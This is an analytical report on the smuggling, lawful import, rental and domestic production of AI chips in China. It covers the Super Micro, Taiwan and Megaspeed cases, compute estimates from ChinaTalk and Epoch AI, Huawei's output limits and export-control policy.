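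The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Because Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers internally, the defendants and Company-1 prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

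Unlike in the Texas and Singapore cases, the people allegedly helping the front company here included a co-founder of the seller, who would have known what the seller's compliance staff wanted to see.

To deceive Super Micro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers at the places where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Photographs in the Justice Department's release show some of the replicas in a rented warehouse at the time of a company audit in August 2025. The defendants later used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number labels onto the replicas.

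The department alleges that the conspirators tried to pass the government inspection, but its description doesn't establish that they succeeded. GZERO goes a little further, writing that the smugglers used dummies to "dupe American inspectors". The replicas would have been worth making only if the conspirators expected an inspector to count machines and read labels without turning anything on. That is one reason to favor tracking software, which reports from a working chip.

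Reporters often confuse two figures from this case, $2.5 billion and $510 million. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The department has not published a figure for the whole period, so the amount diverted lies somewhere between the two. Kara Scannell of CNN wrote that the three men were accused of diverting the full $2.5 billion, which goes beyond the allegation. GZERO treated $510 million as the total, which is probably too low.

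Officials quoted in the same press release also differ somewhat on the scale. One FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" diverted, and another of a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth". The thousands of dummy servers suggest the larger scale, since smugglers would not have needed that many to hide the diversion of only a few hundred.

The $510 million figure covers weeks when the defendants had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for exports to Southeast Asia, was due to take effect on May 15, 2025. If they moved unusually fast in those weeks, applying the same pace to the whole scheme would give far too high a total.

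Each man faces one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two other conspiracy counts, which carry up to five years each. After the arrests, Liaw got bail, Sun stayed in custody pending a hearing and Chang remained at large. Super Micro put the two employees on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said the alleged conduct broke company policy, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

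### Inspectors with an interest in the sale

The Taiwan case concerns newer chips. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung announced charges over 130 servers containing the B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation (Stan, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, 2026). According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 went directly, without the usual stop in a third country. The other 56 never left Taiwan. AP and Stan report nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

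GZERO puts the value of the 74 servers at about $40 million, or roughly $540,000 each. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold about 590 chips, enough for a decent research cluster but too few to train a leading model. The servers in the Singapore charges cost about a fifth as much each, which suggests that many of them held fewer or weaker chips. This is consistent with the Singapore authorities' caution about what the servers contained.

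Prosecutors say some of the defendants set up a company in Japan to move the eight servers that went through that country, and that some made fake websites and falsified customer information. Nvidia's strict review of such sales should have made this difficult. According to the prosecutors' document, Nvidia staff must visit any customer that orders more than eight of these servers.

Prosecutors call a former Nvidia manager the "key figure" and accuse him of authorizing the release of the chips. They identify him only by his family name, Chang. He is not the Super Micro manager in the New York case. Two of the other defendants had worked for Super Micro. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including Chang. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations", and Super Micro said its cooperation had led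 to the arrests of its two former employees.

The Taiwan case exposes a flaw in the inspection system. GZERO reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave customer checks to local salespeople, who have a financial incentive to complete the sale. It also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Even an honest salesperson has little reason to look closely at a half-empty office in Jakarta when doing so could lose them the commission on fifty servers, and the customer knows this. Banks had the same problem when loan officers vetted their own borrowers, and many moved the decision to people whose pay didn't depend on making the loan.

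Huang told senators on December 3 that Nvidia is creating posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. Whether these posts change how a sales office in Taipei works will depend on who makes the visits.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case brought chip smuggling to the attention of most Americans, but it has produced less public evidence than the other cases. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in 2023, which gave it priority access to new chips, and it named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as an "anchor partner". US authorities suspect it passed chips to China, and servers it acquired allegedly ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it complies with American export controls.

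Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, according to the Financial Times. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral and had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year, according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The loan gave a Chinese company a financial claim on a business that Nvidia was treating as a Singaporean partner. A loan isn't diversion, however, and Alibaba says that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. Renting computing power to Alibaba from Malaysia would also have been lawful at the time.

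US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

Jensen Huang attributed the halt to inspections. He told senators that servers often sat in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and that Nvidia had been checking Megaspeed's shipments. Nvidia eventually came to think that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then stopped the sales. GZERO attributes the halt to the Commerce Department's questions about Alice Huang. Both explanations could be true,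 but the halt came so soon after the records request that the government's interest probably mattered.

Nvidia's inspection partly worked. Megaspeed refused to open its boxes, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. But Jensen Huang also testified that he had learned of the American investigation during 2024, so at least five months, and possibly more than a year, passed before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. By then the Commerce Department had already asked for the sales records. Stopping sales could not recover the servers Megaspeed already had.

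Singapore's police had opened their own investigation in February 2025. They say they first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on June 24, the day of the joint inspection. They impounded Alice Huang's passport and returned it in February 2026, when they concluded that they lacked the evidence to charge her over the server declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They gave her a warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

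Megaspeed's servers went on from Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, so Singapore's police needed documents from where the machines started and where they ended up. They particularly wanted help from Super Micro, which they say gave "limited cooperation". They raised this with American officials in July 2025 and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI from September. The United States had its own investigation to protect, which may partly explain the lack of response, and each government was left with part of the evidence.

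BIS added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained on television that the Commerce Department had not done so. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said the department "still needs to explain to Congress why this took so long". Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, a period in which the administration was trying to avoid provoking Beijing, according to Reuters. That makes it hard to tell whether investigators were slow to find enough evidence against Megaspeed or the department waited for other reasons.

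The Justice Department has also sent subpoenas to Nvidia over possible smuggling, some of them months ago. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that the company is cooperating and that investigators don't regard it as a target.

### What Nvidia said about smuggling

For years Huang maintained that there was no evidence that his company's chips were being smuggled to China. He first publicly accepted that it was happening in his testimony on December 3. He told one senator that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. He said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia had found no proof against it.

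Nvidia's supporters say the company may not have had verified evidence of diversion, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. This defense is somewhat plausible for the early period. When Huang claimed "no diversion" in a November 2025 interview, Hsu had already pleaded guilty in Texas, but the Justice Department did not make the case public until December. The Singapore charges were public, but the authorities there did not know whether the servers had gone on to China.

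By then, though, Nvidia had spent five months refusing to sell to a partner that wouldn't let it inspect the boxes. Nvidia could fairly say that it had no proof, but not that it had no evidence, and Huang's statement was stronger than either claim. After the Texas announcement and the Super Micro indictment, a flat denial could no longer be defended.

In his opening statement at the hearing, Huang worded his claim more carefully, saying he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). This claim is about what Nvidia believed rather than what happened to the chips. It may well be true, but judging companies by what they believed rewards them for not looking closely. It is also unclear who at Nvidia was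 responsible for checking. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't in charge of it.

Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". This fits the Singapore case, in which Nvidia sold chips to server makers, which sold servers to Aperia, which allegedly sold them to Shi's companies. The companies and people in the other cases had closer ties to Nvidia. Super Micro, whose co-founder is among the alleged organizers, buys from Nvidia directly. Megaspeed was a member of Nvidia's partner program, and prosecutors in Taiwan accuse an Nvidia employee.

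Large AI systems can be smuggled because a machine that reaches a warehouse by truck can leave the same way. Nvidia also argued that its large systems are too big to smuggle. Huang once said that its Grace Blackwell platform, a cabinet that combines many Blackwell chips with ordinary processors, weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a pocket or a backpack. But the alleged Taiwan smugglers used forklifts and shipping containers, according to the New York Times account that GZERO cites.

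The size argument still has some support for the largest systems, since none of the main cases is known to involve one of the two-ton cabinets. The Taiwan defendants allegedly moved smaller B300 servers, and the Texas network dealt in H100s and H200s. Smuggling larger hardware means hiring a forklift and finding a building with enough power and cooling at the destination. Those costs are small compared with $40 million worth of servers, and a Chinese data center already has the power and cooling.

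## How much computing power reaches China, and by which channel

Chinese organizations get computing power through smuggled chips, lawful imports, chips rented in other countries and chips designed by Chinese companies. Court cases record only the smuggling that investigators have noticed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published after the Super Micro indictment of March 2026, covers all four channels. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

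Two other estimates each cover one channel. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, covers smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (Cassia King, 2026) tries to bound the amount of computing power China rents.

All three use the H100 equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it is a fair guide to training but a poor one to running finished models. This matters for China in particular because it bought 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Yet the H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100e.

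| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Imported lawfully since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Rented from cloud companies | about 670,000, if press reports are accurate | up to 9 million | King |
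| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

Renting is probably the largest channel and certainly the least understood. King's figure of 9 million H100e is an upper bound, and she thinks China rents far less. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity that American AI labs use. The remainder is what Chinese customers could rent if nobody else wanted it. Her lower figure is the total of the deals that journalists have reported. ChinaTalk also started from known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor that Oracle built for ByteDance, and then multiplied to account for unreported deals.

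ChinaTalk took reassurance from a second article, in which Nick Corvino also reached 2.8 million H100e by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI models need. The two men compared results only after they had finished. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's total depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. He calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100e, which becomes 2.8 million if only a fifth of the chips are busy at any time. He based that fraction on conversations and the range other people commonly propose. If two-fifths of the chips were busy, his total would be 1.4 million.

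The estimate for chips physically inside China is better supported. ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled, imported and Chinese-designed chips add up to 1.8 million H100 equivalents, about 9 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) reports a share of about 10 percent since 2022, based largely on customs records.

### Counting smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first serious attempt to measure AI chip smuggling into China. One of its earlier reports had suggested a little over 12,500 chips a year. In June 2025, its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 during 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

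CNAS (2025) drew part of its evidence from three Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of loose cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. The researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Brokers can advertise chips they don't have or that other brokers are also advertising.

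The CNAS model multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI, which borrowed this part of the method, estimates that 38 to 150 sellers each sold 204 to 12,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, gives roughly 118,000, which is close to the CNAS figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, because reporters have met both a student with six chips in his luggage and brokers who handle thousands.

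Epoch AI made a second estimate by adding up every public allegation of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. Epoch counts about 141,000 H100e for Super Micro, assuming that all $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted, and about 111,000 for Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is based on the company having imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may be in China, but they may also be in unopened boxes or in data centers that nobody visited. To allow for this uncertainty, the model includes the possibilities that no chips from Megaspeed reached China and that only half of the Super Micro servers did.

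In its list, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from the Texas network as having reached China, based on the plea deal. Even at $40,000 each, roughly the price of the much newer B300, they would be worth about $71 million, less than half of the $160 million that prosecutors attribute to exports and attempted exports.

To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share is detected. Its median guess is 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80. At 25 percent, the true total is four times what investigators have found, but at 80 percent it is only a quarter more. The group drew on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, at 33 percent. Those comparisons are reasonable for schemes that rely on false paperwork, but a single rate treats large and small schemes alike. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves many more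 people and leaves many more records than one person carrying chips in a suitcase, so investigators have probably found a larger share of the big ones. If so, a rate of 25 percent makes the total too high, because it implies undiscovered smuggling three times as large as all the known cases combined, including Super Micro and Megaspeed.

The estimate based on allegations has a median of 530,000 H100e, and the one based on the resale market has a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results to get a median of 660,000, and it acknowledges that averaging raised the median and narrowed the range. The two methods also share some evidence, since several brokers appear in both. The separate estimates' wider ranges are a better guide. They run from 180,000 to 1.6 million for the allegations and from 230,000 to 2.3 million for resale.

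New smuggling cases can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro indictment. ChinaTalk's cumulative total is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried more of the powerful Blackwell chips in 2025.

Customs data provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on informants or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Importers in China have less reason to hide the goods than exporters in Malaysia, since selling controlled chips isn't a crime in China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100e, and fewer if the declared values included a smuggler's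 markup. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording goods that only pass through a port. The gap also covers all servers, including those without AI chips.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Identifying individual shipments is much harder than noticing that trade totals don't match, and this method finds only goods that were declared honestly.

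The organization also searched Chinese government purchasing records. It found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were usually bought as part of larger contracts and through little-known suppliers. These records are the best evidence of who ends up with the chips, but they cover only public buyers.

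Mahadik, in The Indian Express, cites Reuters as reporting that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to the Chinese military, bought at least $7.5 billion worth of H200s in a single month. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 250,000 chips, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into all of China in 2025. The same article gives $7.5 billion as the value of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed helped send to Chinese firms, so the university figure may be a copying error. The amount is hard to believe even for Megaspeed, whose imports C4ADS puts at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. The university figure is too doubtful to use unless Reuters' own report confirms it.

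The total is probably several hundred thousand H100e, and a million is possible. These chips would be less useful than the same computing power bought in one purchase. A New York Times reporter found vendors whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and Nvidia doesn't repair smuggled clusters. Given the size of the Super Micro case, some of the chips must be in large installations, but many are probably scattered among buyers who could never train a leading model with them.

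### Lawful imports and Beijing's refusals

Most of the chips that China has imported lawfully needed no license because they fell below the threshold then in force. By ChinaTalk's count, China bought about 198,000 A100s before the first controls in October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted those models a year later. The H800s alone provided as much computing power as 116,000 H100s, since the two chips do arithmetic equally fast and differ only in how fast they exchange data with other chips. China then bought H20s. Company accounts support these figures, so the range of estimates is narrow.

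BIS approved the sale of 879,868 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but they did not arrive. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million, according to House committee records described in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both have at least roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the approved chips come to about 880,000 H100e. They would have added almost twice as much computing power as all of China's earlier lawful imports.

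King notes that the government reportedly capped licenses at 75,000 chips per customer, a number that recurs throughout the records. Tencent and ByteDance each got 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD, with subsidiaries buying the AMD chips. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. If the cap applied to each seller separately, a customer could double its allowance by ordering from both.

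Kessler told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped them, so the licensed channel has added almost no computing power in China since December 2025.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20, but in July it relented as part of a trade truce in which China released more rare-earth minerals. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the controls to Bloomberg as a "negotiating chip". Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20, and Nvidia replied that its products had no "backdoors". *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, an August 2025 Reuters story in The Daily Star, reported that Washington issued the first licenses around the same time.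 China then restricted H20 imports itself, so Nvidia could legally sell the chip to customers whose government didn't want them to buy it.

Mahadik writes that Chinese regulators also blocked imports of the H200 to protect the country's own chip industry. He also blames Beijing for Nvidia's write-off of about $4.5 billion on the H20, but the dates rule that out. Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge in April 2025 because of the American restrictions, and in May it said the actual charge was $1 billion lower, both before Beijing stepped in.

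Beijing's refusal is only partial, since Nvidia still sells weaker chips in China. It is also hard to say how many H200s would have been delivered without the refusal, because the American conditions were strict. But any estimate of how many chips a looser American policy would send to China has to account for the possibility that Beijing may refuse them.

### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei dominates Chinese production. ChinaTalk credits it with about 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips since the start of 2024, which together provide about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese-designed chips. Alibaba's chip unit ranks second by chip count, with 470,000, but its chips are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 200,000 chips.

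Some of these chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, TSMC produced more than three million advanced dies (single pieces of silicon) for Chinese AI companies, sometimes in breach of US rules. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. The domestic channel therefore relies partly on stockpiled imports and partly on smuggled parts.

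In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. This year's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same period, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The limit this year is memory. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

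- 750,000 chips use slower, ordinary memory of a kind that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT can already make in quantity. Huawei aims this model, the 950PR, at the stage of a model's work that depends least on memory speed.
- 430,000 use what is left of the foreign stockpile, together with memory that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

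The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory should run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese memory, it would make the equivalent of just under 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI modeled a case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output still reached only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

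Making the processors is China's longer-lasting problem. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. It prints a single layer in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting far more chips. Its systems due this year connect 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia cabinet. It is hard to judge whether such systems work well because Huawei hasn't published performance measurements. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

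Software widens the gap further. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but the run never finished and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek was still running most of its finished models on Western hardware. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, but using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would still reach just 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

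### What the MATCH Act would change

Controls on chipmaking machines hold SMIC back, and the MATCH Act would tighten them. American rules already restrict what American toolmakers can sell to China. The bill targets foreign toolmakers, such as ASML in the Netherlands, the leading maker of lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to Eastland, US officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then have to apply American controls to companies in those countries.

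An earlier version of the provision would have barred foreign companies from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. The version that congressional leaders accepted for the defense act requires them to get US permission instead. This concession is bigger than it sounds, because a ban would have cut the output of existing factories, while a permission requirement would do so only if officials refused. SMIC uses its machines heavily because printing a layer in several passes takes several times as much machine time, and lithography machines soon lose accuracy without maintenance.

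The bill would have little effect on this year's Ascend chips, which Huawei builds largely from memory and silicon that it already has or can make. It could affect the factories that China plans to build much more. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its wafer capacity for memory chips by 2030 and to use a larger share of it for high-bandwidth memory. If that expansion goes very well, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, more than half of what Nvidia will make this year. CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers would need many more machines to expand that much. How many they can buy depends on which tools the final controls cover and whether the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate.

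ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has a lot to lose from a ban. A toolmaker could also make Huang's argument that a ban will create Chinese competitors. That risk seems distant in lithography, since Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

### Does denial speed up Chinese production?

Evidence supports Huang's argument that controls strengthen Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's sales. While H200 shipments were stalled, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Hugging Face's *On the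 Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened.

The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused China's push to build its own chip industry. In 2017, five years before the first chip controls, China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its new national venture fund for technologies such as AI and semiconductors is worth about $138 billion, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*. Huawei released the first version of CANN, its rival to Nvidia's software, in 2018. It was producing Ascend chips in quantity from early 2024, while Chinese companies were buying hundreds of thousands of H20s. The strongest evidence that Beijing wants its own industry regardless of the controls is that it turned away H20s and H200s when they were available.

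The H20 period is an imperfect test because Chinese companies were buying a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. If they could have bought H100s freely, Huawei might have had fewer customers. Beijing may also have turned the H200 away partly because it had learned from earlier American bans not to depend on Nvidia. Without any controls, China might have been content to import.

An American ban gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei is short of memory this year, and an extra order from Tencent doesn't produce any. Even if Huawei would not have made a single Ascend in 2026 without the controls, an assumption generous to Huang, China would have gained 880,000 H100e from them. That is almost exactly what BIS approved for sale in six months and about a quarter of what sellers asked to ship. Denying the sales would therefore have deprived China of at least as much computing power as it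 created, and under any realistic assumption a good deal more. This assumes that Beijing would have let the H200s in.

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years.

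Huang's case is stronger over a longer period, and it rests more on what Huawei learns than on how much it produces. Nvidia's software improved because the best AI developers used it and complained about problems, which Nvidia then fixed. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek's failed training run was a setback for Huawei, but Huawei's engineers presumably learned what was wrong. Chinese developers also tend to publish how their models work, which makes it easier for Huawei to design chips for them. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously, though it describes the process as only beginning.

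Better software would help Huawei little without chips to run it on. Huawei gains customers because of the controls on chips, but the controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit what it can sell them. If Washington kept the ban on advanced chips but let the controls on tools weaken, Huawei would have both the customers and the means to supply them, which is the outcome Huang warns about.

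## Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips that US rules barred it from buying, and on the usual reading of those rules nobody involved broke the law. The company signed a contract with a data center operator in a country such as Malaysia, where the chips stayed. It copied its training data to the operator's servers, its engineers logged in from China to run the training, and weeks later they copied the finished model back to China.

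A finished model is small compared with the machines that produce it. The 395-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's H100 datasheet would fit on a portable drive. Training data takes up more room. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) reports that engineers from a Chinese company carried 80 terabytes of it to Malaysian data centers to train models there and bring them back to China. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take more than a week.

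### Why the rules followed the hardware

BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale. BIS similarly took the view that people abroad could use a program on an American server without a license as long as they couldn't download it.

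The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left that advice in place when the chip controls began thirteen years later. In October 2023 it extended the license requirement to chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but it did not expressly mention rented computing power. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy an H100, but it could apparently rent one from a Malaysian company without a license.

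BIS came closer to restricting the practice in May 2025, when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. It warned that supplying chips to a data center that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military intelligence work, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. A foreign company that trained models with military uses for Chinese companies could be added to the Entity List. A red flag requires a seller to ask more questions but doesn't ban the sale. The abandoned rule's control on model parameters might have applied to a Chinese company taking a finished model home.

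### The market in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), although their economies are far from the ten largest. In the article's view, smugglers probably took some of the chips, but there was little reason to smuggle them when renting seemed to be legal. Singapore ranks high partly because companies use it as a billing address.

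Malaysia has the largest market that anyone has described in detail. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said the country had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed some of it to Microsoft and Oracle, but much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies directly. Three gigawatts could power about two million H100s, twice as many as ChinaTalk estimates China rents worldwide, so much of the capacity must be for ordinary computing or still unfinished. The figure is therefore better evidence of how fast developers were building than of how many AI chips they had installed.

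Chinese and American suppliers work close together there. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, said the Malaysian developer YTL Power had announced one project with Nvidia and another with GDS, a Chinese data center operator, on sites across the street from each other. An inspector would have to know which building a server belonged in, although the sites' proximity doesn't mean GDS could use Nvidia's chips.

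Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is the best-known company to seek chips this way. In August 2026 it signed contracts to rent 32 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Bloomberg found the contracts in filings with regulators in Beijing. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million), nearly four times the price of the B300 servers in the Taiwan smuggling case.

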